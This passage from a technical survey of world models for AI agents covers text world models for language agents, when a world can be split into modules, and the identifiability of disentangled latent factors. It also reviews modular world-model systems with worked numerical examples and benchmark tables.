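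### Three ways to give a language agent a world model

A language agent works through text, such as web pages and terminal output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define a *text world model* as one that describes its predictions in text. The agent could make these predictions itself, switch between small add-ons called adapters, or consult another model:

| Arrangement | What separates prediction from action | What remains shared |
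|---|---|---|
| One model predicts and acts | The instructions in the prompt | All weights, including those for language and common facts |
| One base model with two adapters | A small set of extra weights for each role | The base model's language and common facts, and the rule that selects an adapter |
| A separate predictor | Its own weights | The text that passes between the models, and the rule for when to consult the predictor |

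Simia, which Li and colleagues survey, shows how flexible the first arrangement is. A single language model plays the user, the agent and the environment, and it has generated over 90,000 artificial transitions from a few examples. Such a model has a separate interface, but its training is not separate if developers later tune it on the agent's rewards.

An *adapter* adds a small correction to a frozen weight matrix $W$, usually in the form $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a width of 16, the adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. With one adapter for prediction and another for action, rewards can train the action adapter without changing the prediction adapter. This resembles Dreamer 4's reinforcement learning phase, in which only the heads change. However, both roles inherit the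 base model's errors about the world.

In the third arrangement, any agent can query the predictor, and developers can replace either the agent or the predictor. If both began as the same pretrained model, each has a copy of that model's knowledge of language and common facts, much as the small networks held two adders. For Word2World, a system of this type, developers collected between 40,000 and 70,000 runs in each of five text environments and trained language models to predict the next state. In structured environments such as ALFWorld, a household simulation, about 99% of single-step predictions were correct.

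That figure applies to situations like those in the training runs. A fixed predictor can become less accurate as the policy changes, as the one in ScienceWorld did. The figure also measures the forecasts rather than any improvement in the agent's results.

### When the descriptions don't match

Separate models need a common way to describe a state. A web page can take thousands of tokens to describe, while a click may change only a few elements, so some predictors return just the change. Li and colleagues report that short descriptions of changes work about as well as full pages for comparing actions over a few steps, but that their performance drops fastest as plans get longer.

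Suppose an agent is ordering a printer and uses a predictor to find out what will happen if it clicks "Add to basket". The predictor outputs "The basket now contains one printer." This is correct, and it is enough to choose between that click and a useless one. But the page also displays a warning that the seller doesn't deliver to the agent's address. If the agent passes only the short description back to the predictor to find out what clicking "Check out" will do, the predictor has to infer the rest of the page and may well predict a successful order. The rollout would then continue as if the order had been placed.

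If each description has a 5% chance of omitting something that matters later, a ten-step rollout has about a 60% chance of keeping all the information needed, even if every stated change is correct. Training the predictor on more clicks won't help if the description format leaves out necessary information, such as a warning.

The same problem arises when the courier and the cleaner consult one predictor. The courier might describe the fire door as open, while the cleaner describes the corridor as clear. A latent dynamics model would reject a list of numbers of the wrong length, but a language model accepts either sentence and produces a plausible continuation.

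A structured record with separate fields for the door and the corridor can make such gaps easier to detect, because a program can check for empty fields. DynaWeb, another system in the survey, keeps the full page and applies each predicted change to it, so the delivery warning stays until a prediction removes it.

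## When can a model of the world be broken into parts?

A record with separate fields for the fire door and the corridor works well only if the door and the corridor have little effect on each other. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon called systems with this property *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak but not zero between parts.

One of his examples is an insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose it has two rooms of two cubicles each. The cubicles in room A start at 30° and 10°, and those in room B at 20° and 0°. Every hour, the difference between the cubicles in a room shrinks by half, but the difference between the two rooms' averages shrinks by only 1%. After five hours, the cubicles in each room differ by 0.6°, while the rooms' averages still differ by 9.5°.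 The averages take about 300 hours to come within half a degree of each other.

A model of room A that leaves out room B predicts an average of 20° forever. After five hours it is wrong by a quarter of a degree, and after 300 hours by almost 5°. Separate models of weakly linked parts can therefore be good enough for short rollouts and misleading for long ones. In this case, the model of room A needs only room B's average temperature to correct the error, not the reading in every cubicle.

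### A grid with one obstacle

In other cases, the split is exact. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, illustrate this with a robot on a grid that can move left, right, up or down. On a 10 × 10 grid, a monolithic model, with one table for everything, needs 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries. But the robot's next column depends only on its current column and the move, and the same goes for rows. Two tables of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries, 800 in total, therefore contain the same information. The split still works at the outer walls because the last column is the same in every row. Boyd and colleagues compute the reward in a third component, so neither table includes the goal.

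If the cell in column 5, row 5 is blocked, a step right from column 4 still works in nine rows but fails in row 5, so the column table needs the row as an input. The row table needs the column for the same reason. Each table grows tenfold to 4,000 entries, but the two together are still a fifth of the size of the full table.

The engineer could keep the two small tables and accept a few errors. Only four of the 396 combinations of a free cell and a move run into the obstacle. However, the column table holds only one number for "right" from column 4. That number is 0.9 if the training runs cover all ten rows equally, but 0.5 if the robot made half of those attempts in row 5. The entry therefore depends on how the robot behaved while collecting the data, so the table fails the test for separation in content. Keeping the small tables and adding a list of the four exceptions would be better.

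### Composing and decomposing transducers

Boyd and colleagues describe world models as *transducers*, machines with inputs, outputs and memory. At each step, a transducer with memory state $r$ receives an input $x$, then produces an output $y$ and a new memory state $r'$ with probability $T(y, r' \mid x, r)$. In a world model, the inputs are actions, the outputs are observations and the memory is the latent state.

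Two transducers can form a larger one if the second receives the original input and the first one's output. If $z$ is the second transducer's output and $s$ its memory, the combined probability is

$$V(y, z, r', s' \mid x, r, s) = T(y, r' \mid x, r)\;U(z, s' \mid x, y, s)$$

For a solar-powered Mars rover, a weather module might give a clear sky a probability of 0.7. A battery module might give a full charge a probability of 0.6 if the sky is clear and the motors are running. With the motors running, the probability of a clear sky and a full charge is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Boyd and colleagues prove that if each module is the smallest possible perfect predictor of its outputs, so is the combination, which means that a correct split doesn't waste memory.

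It is harder to go the other way and find the modules inside a monolithic model. If the hidden variables are available, as they are in a simulator, Boyd and colleagues use a measure called *intransducibility*. It adds up the following quantity over all time steps:

$$I\big[\text{future memory and outputs}\,;\ \text{past}\ \big|\ \text{present memory, present and future inputs}\big]$$

Here $I[A; B \mid C]$ is the amount of information that $B$ adds about $A$ once $C$ is known. In a real transducer, the memory holds all the relevant information from the past, so the total is zero. On the empty grid, the present column and the coming moves determine all the future columns, so the robot's earlier rows add no information. With the obstacle in place, the earlier rows help predict whether the next step right will fail, so the total is above zero.

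The algorithm looks for the smallest set of outputs and memory variables that scores zero when everything else serves as input. It also checks that the remaining variables can run without that set. Then it removes the set as a module and repeats the search on the rest.

Boyd and colleagues work through this for a rover with records of its motor and heater commands, camera images, sunlight, outside temperature, internal temperature and battery voltage. The hidden variables are its position, the weather, the battery's charge and the true internal temperature:

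| Candidate module | Result |
|---|---|
| Camera images, with position as memory | Passes, because the commands affect the view only by moving the rover |
| Voltage, with battery charge as memory | Fails, because the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature |
| Internal temperature alone | Fails, because the heater depends on the available power |
| Voltage and internal temperature together | Passes |
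| Sunlight and outside temperature, with weather as memory | Passes, and needs no input from the rover |

The algorithm ends with a navigation module, a weather module, a joint module for power and heat, and the commands as the source of inputs. If each of the four hidden variables had ten possible values, a single memory covering all four would need 10,000 states, while the separate memories would need 10 + 10 + 100 = 120.

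As with the battery and the heater, the method would keep the two coordinates of the grid with the obstacle in one module, because each affects the other and the method allows influence in only one direction between modules. A single blocked cell is enough to cause this, because the split must be exact.

Once the model is split into modules, engineers can leave some of them out. For a daytime drive with plenty of power, they can train a driving policy on the navigation module alone. At night, when the rover is parked and has to stay warm, they can drop navigation but need the rest. The daytime model takes less computation to run, but it can't predict how long the battery will last, so an agent with a different goal may not be able to use it.

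### Finding modules without hidden variables

When only the inputs and outputs are visible, Boyd and colleagues use a second measure, *acausality*. To test whether $X$ could be the input of a module with output $Y$, they add up over time

$$I\big[\text{past } Y\,;\ \text{future } X\ \big|\ \text{past } X\big]$$

An output can't contain information about inputs that haven't arrived yet, so the total has to be zero.

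Suppose someone sets a switch by tossing a coin every second, and a lamp shows the switch's position one second late. Given the switch's past, the lamp's past doesn't help predict the switch's next position, so the acausality from switch to lamp is zero. But given the lamp's past, the switch's past does help predict the lamp's next state, because the switch's latest position determines it. The acausality from lamp to switch is therefore one bit per second, so the lamp can't be the input.

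The measure can show that an arrangement fits the data but can't establish that it is the real one. If the lamp followed the switch without delay, both directions would score zero, as they would for the warning light and siren that always come on together. Two lamps that follow one hidden switch with different delays would also pass the test, with the faster lamp treated as input to the slower one. That model would forecast correctly until someone unscrewed the faster lamp. Boyd and colleagues note that the decomposition may not be unique even when the hidden variables are available.

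The theory also covers only *feedforward* networks, in which past outputs can't affect future inputs. A rover that brakes when its camera shows a rock isn't feedforward, because the image influences the next command. Recordings of most working agents contain this kind of feedback, which Boyd and colleagues leave to future work.

The measures also need probabilities for long histories. If each of the rover's seven recorded variables had only ten possible readings, there would be $10^{70}$ ten-step histories. Engineers would have to use approximations, and they would need statistical tests to tell real links from noise. Boyd and colleagues include no case studies. The rover is a worked example in which they reason out which tests would pass. They name tests on trained world models and large neural networks as a priority.

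### Why the data may not reveal the parts

The transducer methods start with a list of variables, such as voltage and temperature. A model that learns from images has to find its variables first, and the data may fit the wrong variables just as well as the right ones.

Suppose an overhead camera has photographed the robot equally often in every cell of the empty grid, and nobody recorded the moves. Number the columns and rows from 0 to 9. Each photograph can be described by the robot's column $x$ and row $y$, or by $u$, the last digit of $x + y$, and $v$, the last digit of $x + 2y$. For column 3, row 4, $u$ is 7 and $v$ is 1. Every pair of $u$ and $v$ belongs to exactly one cell, all values are equally common, and knowing $u$ gives no information about $v$. A decoder can turn $u$ and $v$ into the same photographs as $x$ and $y$. But $u$ and $v$ each depend on both the column and the row,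 so neither corresponds to a part of the world.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A *disentangled* representation has a separate number for each factor that varies in the world. Any two or more independent continuous factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every original factor and the overall distribution stays exactly the same. The mixed factors can therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies. A method that receives only the images can't tell whether the original or the mixed factors produced them, so whichever description it returns is wrong in one of the two cases. Rotated latent coordinates are a special case, but the theorem doesn't depend on the bell curve's symmetry.

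The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. The decoder needed for $x$ and $y$ might be simpler than the one needed for $u$ and $v$, in which case a method that favours simple decoders would find the grid's real coordinates. But that preference is an assumption about the world that the method's designer has to build in.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such built-in preferences work. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The starting point and training settings seemed to matter more than the method. The team found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors, which are the labels this kind of learning is meant to do without. They also found no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the amount of data needed for later tasks. All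 six methods were variants of one type of image model, and the images were unconnected stills, whereas a world model can also learn from how scenes change over time.

### Assumptions that help

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data determine it uniquely, or up to a stated ambiguity such as the order of the numbers. Researchers have found several kinds of extra information that make a world's parts identifiable.

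The most direct way to identify the factors is a known *intervention*, in which someone changes one factor and leaves the others alone. If an engineer moves the robot one column to the right and records that only one factor changed, this rules out $u$ and $v$, because both change.

An agent's own actions can play a similar role. Each move on the grid changes either $x$ or $y$, but it changes both $u$ and $v$. A method that searches for the description in which each action changes the fewest numbers will find $x$ and $y$. A monolithic model without that constraint can use $u$ and $v$ and still predict the result of every move correctly.

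Actions help only if they vary enough. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a world with dynamics $z' = Az + Ba$ plus Gaussian noise, where the observations fully determine the hidden state $z$. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and the recordings come from a controller that always chooses $a = -0.5z$. The average next state is then $0.5z$. A model with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$ fits the recordings equally well, although in that model the actions have no effect.

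Random variation in the actions would identify the correct $B$, but a little variation gives only weak evidence. If the random part of the action has a variance of 0.01, a model with the wrong $B$ can have a squared error in training only a hundredth as large as its squared error for an action one unit away from the controller's usual one. A low training loss is therefore a poor guide to how accurately the model will forecast under a new policy.

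The theorem of Zhang and colleagues also requires the least predictable part of the state to be more predictable than any nonlinear function of the rest. In the earlier example, $x$ keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and $y$ keeps 0.5. The present value of $x$ therefore explains 81% of the variation in the next $x$ and 66% of the variation in its square, while the present value of $y$ explains only 25% of the variation in the next $y$. Because the square of $x$ is easier to forecast than $y$, the theorem does not guarantee that training recovers both quantities. Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that training recovers the state only up to a rotation. The forecasts are then correct for every action, but the parts may still be mixed together.

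Changes in the environment are another source of evidence. If every recording of the corridor comes from the dry floor, the data can't be used to separate the effect of the floor from the effect of the wheels. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) proves that if the recordings cover environments that differ enough, a model can recover the hidden variables that distinguish one environment's dynamics from another's, except for their order, scale and zero point. If the designers allow for more hidden variables than there are, the extra ones contain only noise.

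The remaining approach relies on *sparsity*, meaning that each part of the world affects only some of what the agent observes. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent number mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. In a Gaussian world, no statistic of the latent numbers can reveal the mixing, but their links to the image can. Suppose the cup's position affects 100 pixels and the knife's affects 150 others. Two separate numbers have 250 links to pixels in total, while two mixed numbers have 500, because each affects all 250 pixels.

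Zheng and colleagues start from a model that has recovered the state up to a rotation and choose the rotation with the fewest links between factors and observed variables. They prove that this recovers the factors up to sign and order if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and their effects don't cancel out. The sets may overlap, but the condition fails if, for example, a lamp's brightness and colour affect exactly the same pixels.

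### Using words to find the parts

In *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Huang (2025) use instructions as the additional information. Their system, WM3C, builds on DreamerV3. In an instruction such as "push ball", the verb and the object each control a separate block of the latent state. Wang and Huang prove that, under certain assumptions, training recovers each block separately. The numbers within a block may still be mixed, so the ball's position and size could be entangled with each other but not with the verb's effect.

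The proof compares instructions that differ in one word. Suppose the verb block contains $n$ numbers, $s_1$ to $s_n$, and let $\hat s$ be a learned number outside that block. If the split is clean, changing $\hat s$ doesn't change any of the $s_i$. Let $\ell_i$ be the amount by which $s_i$ does change, which we can call the leak. Replacing a baseline verb with verb $k$ while keeping the object the same should leave the distribution of $\hat s$ unaffected, which leads to

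$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{ki}\,\ell_i = 0$$

where $d_{ki}$ measures how the new verb shifts the distribution of $s_i$. If the block contains only one number, the equation is $d\,\ell = 0$, so the leak has to be zero unless the two verbs have the same effect. With $n$ numbers, $n$ sufficiently different replacements force all the leaks to zero. The theorem therefore needs $n + 1$ verbs, and synonyms don't count.

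It makes five assumptions, and each can fail on a real robot:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The image and the reward determine the state through a smooth, reversible function | One object hides another |
| No whole region of states has zero probability | Two solid objects can't overlap |
| Probabilities change smoothly with the state | A drawer often sits in exactly the closed position |
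| Given the words, the previous state and the action, the latent numbers vary independently | One unexpected bump moves two objects |
| Each block's word takes enough values with different effects | The recordings contain only two verbs |

The theorem also assumes that only one word directly controls each block. Wang and Huang point out that "open" can mean different things for a door and a window, so they adjust WM3C's dynamics for new combinations. The number of tasks needed grows with the sum of the blocks' sizes if engineers identify one block at a time, but with the product if one model learns all the blocks at once.

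Wang and Huang tested the theorem on artificial data with three blocks, generated to match their description of the world. Each learned block matched the correct true block with an $R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Its $R^2$ with the other blocks was 0.04 to 0.12. DreamerV3, which isn't designed to separate the blocks, did considerably worse. So the method can find a split when one exists and can be detected from the data. In practice, Wang and Huang found that the words can have too little influence on the data, so they added a loss that ties each block to its own word. They acknowledge that real applications can't easily meet every condition.

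### Why did the split fail?

A model may fail to split into useful modules because of the world, the data or the training. The grid can illustrate all three causes.

With the obstacle in place, the world itself doesn't split exactly into columns and rows, so more data only makes the link between them clearer. Engineers can use one larger module for both coordinates, give one coordinate's module the other coordinate as an input, or list the exceptions.

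Even on the empty grid, the data may not show that the row and column can be modeled separately. Suppose every recorded run starts in the bottom left corner and alternates between one step right and one step up. The row then always equals the column or trails it by one. A model that computes the row from the column fits every run, and no training method can establish from these runs that the robot could have gone right without going up. The engineers need different recordings or an assumption that takes their place.

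Even with an empty grid and recordings of every move in every cell, training can end with a network that uses $u$ and $v$. The network's forecasts are already correct, so switching to other variables would not lower the prediction loss. The engineers could add a loss that favours sparse links or try other random starting points. The choice of starting point made a large difference in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues.

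Training can also fall short of the theorems in a more basic way, because they usually describe a model that has reached the lowest possible loss. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how close real systems come. They call a latent world model *faithful* if its latent state preserves the full state of the environment and if

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))$$

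Here $r$ encodes a true state as a latent one, $f$ is the true dynamics, and $\hat f$ is the learned dynamics. Encoding a state and then applying $\hat f$ should give the same result as applying $f$ and then encoding.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and another agent, TD-MPC2, on three simple simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with an arm. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their latent rollouts were inaccurate after a few steps. On the cart task, all three systems' forecasts from images diverged from the actual run within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Separate probes could usually recover positions accurately from the latent states, but they recovered velocities less accurately, especially in the models that learned from images. The researchers conclude that none of the systems solved its task by faithfully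 modelling the dynamics.

The measurements covered the whole state rather than its division into parts, but a model with poor information about velocity can't contain a good velocity module. Training seems a likely cause of the poor velocity information, because the dynamics are simple and a sequence of images shows how fast things move. The data could also be partly responsible, because the test runs came from a random policy designed to cover many states, whereas DreamerV3 learns from its own play.

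On the grid, an engineer can find out why a network mixed the coordinates by writing the two small tables by hand and testing them on new runs. If they forecast worse than a single large table, the world doesn't split that way. If they forecast as well as the large table, but so do other pairs of tables that disagree about untried moves, the recordings are too narrow. If they forecast as well and no other such pair does, the problem is in the training. For a robot in a kitchen, nobody can write the correct tables in advance, so engineers may have to collect new recordings and retrain the model before they can identify the cause.

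## How well do world models with built-in parts work?

Designers can choose a world model's parts before training and control what information each one receives, instead of relying on the trained network to divide the world usefully. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023) presents a model with three branches. One takes the agent's action as input and forecasts whatever the agent controls. Another forecasts things that move by themselves, such as passing cars, and a third represents whatever stays the same. A trolley that rolls when a robot pushes it has to share a branch with the robot, so an engineer who replaces the robot and its branch also loses the forecasts of the trolley.

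### An agent, a background and four numbers

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *BRICKS-WM*, divide the world model into an agent and a background, with a narrow channel between them. At each step, the model multiplies three probabilities:

$$p(s'_{\text{ag}} \mid s_{\text{ag}}, a)\;\cdot\; p(z \mid s'_{\text{ag}}, a)\;\cdot\; p(s'_{\text{bg}} \mid s_{\text{bg}}, z)$$

The agent module predicts the next latent state of the robot's body, $s'_{\text{ag}}$. An interface module turns that state and the action into four numbers, $z$. The background module then predicts the rest of the scene from its own previous state and $z$. When a robot pushes a trolley, $z$ might encode the force of the push, and the background module would predict where the trolley rolls. It would make the same prediction for any robot that produced the same $z$, so engineers could keep the module when they change robots.

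This divides the world model into parts but doesn't separate it from the policy. The policy learns from imagined rollouts, much as in DreamerV3, and uses the latent states of both the agent and the background.

The channel runs only from the agent module to the background. If the trolley hits a wall, the robot behind it stops too, but the agent module receives no information from the background that would let it predict this. Zhang and colleagues reply that the encoder infers the agent's latent state from images, so the latent state can reflect the effects of the surroundings. However, any knowledge of the wall would then be in the agent module, which engineers discard when they change robots. Zhang and colleagues accept this trade-off and expect the design to work less well where objects strongly affect each other in both directions.

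A channel that could carry anything might pass on the position of every limb, and the background module would come to depend on one particular body. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise $z$ for departing from a standard bell curve. For a single number with a bell-shaped distribution of mean $m$ and variance $v$, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + v - 1 - \ln v\right)$$

The penalty is zero for pure noise, with $m = 0$ and $v = 1$. For a signal of 1, it is 0.8 if the variance is 0.25 and 2.3 if the variance is 0.01, so more precise signals have a higher penalty. Training multiplies the penalty by 0.01 and adds it to the prediction loss. Sending a detail therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than the weighted penalty it adds.

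Training was unstable without the penalty, and the reused backgrounds usually did worse. When the penalty's weight was 1 instead of 0.01, the channel carried too little information, and returns fell on the fastest tasks.

The penalty doesn't determine what the numbers mean. Two robots' signals could be incompatible, like those of the corridor encoders that number the cells from opposite ends, and the background module would then predict that the trolley will move the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues prove that the background forecasts carry over if both agents produce the same distribution of $z$ after comparable histories. They treat the bell curve as a practical way to help meet that condition, not as a guarantee.

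### Moving the background to another task

To reuse a background, Zhang and colleagues copy it into a new model along with the encoder and decoder. They freeze most of the encoder and the recurrent core of the background dynamics, but keep training the dynamics' output layers. They train the agent module, the interface and the reward predictor from scratch. A small *adapter* network between the interface and the background can correct for differences in how the two agents use the channel.

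They tested this on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the highest possible return is 1,000. The table shows returns after 500,000 steps in the new task, with two monolithic models trained from scratch for comparison:

| | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Hopper Hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background from Walker Walk | – | 746 ± 4 | 722 ± 78 | 321 ± 100 |
| Background from Walker Run | 940 ± 9 | – | 566 ± 112 | 97 ± 88 |
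| Background from Cheetah Run | 780 ± 37 | 318 ± 23 | – | 249 ± 69 |
| Background from Hopper Hop | 653 ± 124 | 309 ± 22 | 598 ± 99 | – |
| DreamerV3 from scratch | 958 ± 12 | 636 ± 113 | 821 ± 56 | 281 ± 42 |
| TD-MPC2 from scratch | 952 ± 10 | 662 ± 20 | 455 ± 58 | 194 ± 20 |

With the background from Walker Walk, the return on Walker Run was clearly higher than with either monolithic model, but with the background from Cheetah Run it was less than half as high. Of the twelve transfers, two beat both monolithic models, four fell between them, and six did worse than both, though one of those six was close. The step count also excludes training on the original task.

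These transfers test separation in content. But Walker Walk and Walker Run use the same body at different speeds, so the best result shows reuse for a new goal rather than by a new agent. A monolithic model of the walker might have transferred equally well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

They did test how much of the benefit came from the encoder and decoder. In a control experiment, they copied those two components but reset the recurrent core of the background dynamics, which then had to learn the new task from scratch:

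| Transfer | Reused core, 100,000 steps | Reset core, 100,000 steps | Reused core, 500,000 steps | Reset core, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk to Walker Run | 247 | 221 | 746 | 742 |
| Walker Walk to Cheetah Run | 465 | 316 | 722 | 689 |
| Walker Walk to Hopper Hop | 0 | 21 | 321 | 167 |
| Walker Run to Walker Walk | 750 | 661 | 940 | 951 |

The reused dynamics gave the agent a head start in three of the four cases but made almost no difference to the final return on Walker Run. The 746 is therefore weak evidence for reusable dynamics. Hopper Hop has the largest final gap, but its runs varied so much (± 100 and ± 215) that the gap may be due to chance.

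The background in these tasks is also mostly a floor, seen by a camera that follows the body. The agent module has to learn from scratch each time how feet push against the floor. The tests include nothing like a trolley that keeps rolling after the robot lets go.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the channel controls the background. They added a sine wave to one of the four numbers during 50 imagined steps of Cheetah Run, counted the pixels that changed, and repeated this for each number. Background pixels changed 3.7 to 5.2 times as often as foreground pixels. In a separate rollout, varying one number moved the floor up and down but not sideways.

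So the background module responds to the channel, but the agent module never receives $z$, so a large effect on the body would have been surprising. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the floor moves correctly.

### Which parts help the policy?

A kitchen has more than two parts, and they affect one another. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, give each object its own latent state, made up of constant properties $c$, such as colour or mass, and changing properties $d$, such as position. Leaving out random noise, the changing properties of object $i$ follow

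$$d_i' = f_{\text{self}}(d_i, c_i, a) + \sum_{j \in N(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d_i, d_j, c_j)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of objects that interact with object $i$ at that moment. While nothing touches a kettle, only the first term applies. When the robot's arm grips it, the arm adds a second term, and the kettle can add one to the arm's equation too. The model learns from video which of these links are active at each step.

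A high-level policy chooses which objects should interact next, such as the arm and the kettle, then the kettle and the stove. A low-level policy finds the movements that make this happen. Feng and colleagues removed components one at a time and measured success rates on LIBERO's robot tasks:

| Version | Single tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81% | 70% |
| No split between constant and changing properties | 77% | 64% |
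| Every object linked to every other at all times | 63% | 52% |
| World model trained on random actions | 64% | 48% |
| No high-level policy | 58% | 42% |

Learning which objects interact mattered much more than separating constant properties from changing ones. Training on random actions hurt performance about as much as linking every object to every other, so a model with built-in parts still needs good data. Removing the high-level policy hurt performance the most. Dividing the model into objects seems to help most when the policy can use the same division to break a task into steps.

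The full system handled objects with new attributes better than monolithic models did. In iGibson, a household simulation, it succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 62% for DreamerV3 and 65% for TD-MPC2. But on a simpler pushing and switching task, TD-MPC2 did slightly better than the full system (95% against 91%).

Its image predictions were also much closer to the real images than DreamerV3's. On one robot-arm benchmark, a measure of visual difference was 0.007 for the full object-based system and 0.042 for DreamerV3. But it was 0.009 for DINO-WM, which doesn't divide the scene into objects, and DINO-WM did slightly better in a simulated kitchen. DINO-WM and the object-based system both use a pretrained image encoder, which may explain much of the improvement over DreamerV3. The object-based system also relies on a pretrained component to find the objects, and what it learns about interactions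 carries over mainly to kinds of objects it has already encountered.

### When several agents share a world

Other agents are the hardest objects to forecast because they have their own policies. Suppose the courier robot and the cleaning robot train together in one world model. If the courier's latent state includes the cleaner's location, the courier can learn to avoid a corridor that the cleaner is about to mop. In the real building, the courier can't see the cleaner, so it can't tell when to avoid the corridor.

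*Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control* (ICML 2026) uses a separate module for each agent and a shared module for the environment. While the agents act, each agent module processes only what its own agent observes. The environment module learns to generate imagined futures with the same division of information, so a policy can't train on information it won't have when it acts. The paper reports faster learning and better final performance than earlier methods.

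In *MA-JEPA* (2026), each agent has a local world model, and a joint model, present only during training, captures how the agents affect one another. The system matched or beat the strongest competing method on four of eight combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. It is still an open question whether its latent states separate the physics from each agent's identity and from the agents' interactions.

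### Writing the world and learning the task

In *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026), engineers write the whole world model as a graph, and none of it is trained. Each node estimates a quantity, such as the position of a gripper, and each edge encodes a known physical relation, such as how the joints of an arm determine where the gripper is. The robot tries to minimize certain values, such as the distance to a target, that depend on these estimates. It can use the graph to calculate how a small change to its motor commands would alter each value.

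Several paths through the graph may connect the motors to a cost. For example, a robot looking for a target could lower its expected distance by driving towards the likeliest spot or by first getting a better view. A small learned policy decides how to combine the paths:

$$a' = a - \Xi \sum_{p} \kappa_p\, \nabla_p\, g$$

Here $\nabla_p g$ is the change in cost along path $p$, the weights $\kappa_p$ add up to 1, and $\Xi$ is a matrix that can stretch the combined step or turn it by less than 90 degrees. Suppose an arm is reaching past an obstacle. The reaching cost gives a step of (1, 0), straight ahead, and the obstacle cost gives (−0.6, 0), straight back. Equal weights give a combined step of (0.2, 0), and no choice of weights produces a sideways step. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ turns the combined step into (0.2, 0.1), which starts moving the arm around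 the obstacle.

Sebastián and colleagues justify the split by asking how well different kinds of model explain the data once one accounts for their flexibility. A flexible model spreads its prior probability over many possible settings, so each one starts with less. With $V$ for the range of settings a model allows and $\ell$ for the log-probability of the data under its best setting, the comparison is approximately

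$$\log\frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{split})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{joint})} \approx \log\frac{V_{\text{joint}}}{V_{\text{world}}\,V_{\text{task}}} + \left(\ell_{\text{split}} - \ell_{\text{joint}}\right)$$

Suppose there are 10 possible versions of the physics and 10 possible strategies for a task. A joint model has 100 possible combinations. If engineers already know the physics, a split model has only 10, so the data support it 10 times as strongly when both models fit equally well. If the engineers wrote down the wrong physics and this makes the data 10 times less likely under the split model, the advantage disappears.

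If the physics also has to be learned, a split model has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations for one task, the same as the joint model, so in this simple case the whole advantage comes from already knowing the physics. With several tasks, splitting helps even if the physics has to be learned. For three tasks, three joint models have 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations in total, while one shared version of the physics with three strategies has 10 × 10³ = 10,000.

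The argument requires the world's parameters to stay the same when the task changes, and the prior to divide into parts that can be handled separately. It also uses a bell-curve approximation around the best settings and assumes a complete written description of the world. Sebastián and colleagues leave the case of a partly learned world model to future work. They also give an example that doesn't divide neatly, in which the best way to grasp a hammer depends both on its shape and weight and on whether the robot will drive a nail or hand the hammer over.

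They tested the method on three jobs: a drone and a ground robot searching for targets, two arms passing an object around an obstacle, and several robots taking turns to hold a door open by standing on pressure plates. Policies that learned motor commands from scratch scored close to zero on all three. The split method needed only ten demonstrations per job. A search policy trained with two to six targets lost only 5% of its performance when tested with ten targets.

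The learned policies then ran on real robots without retraining. The versions trained from rewards and from demonstrations each succeeded in all eight searches, and the arms completed nine of ten handovers. The failed handover required a movement beyond the arm's motor limits, which were not included in the graph. With the pressure plates, the reward-trained version succeeded in all four runs and the demonstration-trained version in three. The failure with the plates also occurred in simulation, which suggests that the learned policy caused it rather than the world model.

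This system is separate in interface and in training, and its success with extra obstacles and new hardware is good evidence that it is also separate in content. But the learned policies it beat had to learn the physics, so the comparison shows the value of a correct world model more clearly than the value of keeping that model separate from the agent.

### Hundreds of small programs

Someone still has to write that world model. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write it as many short Python programs. A world model written as a program is automatically separate in interface, because anyone can run it with a state and action of their choice.

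The system starts with a demonstration of a video game that lasts less than a minute. A language model receives a few frames as text, listing the objects, the player's action and what changed. It suggests possible reasons, such as "touching a ladder sets the player's vertical speed to −4", and turns each reason into a program. The system converts every program into a probability distribution. The value the program sets gets most of the probability, other values get a little, and anything the program leaves alone stays equally likely to take any value. It then multiplies the distributions, raising each to the power of a weight $\theta_i$:

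$$p(o' \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o' \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

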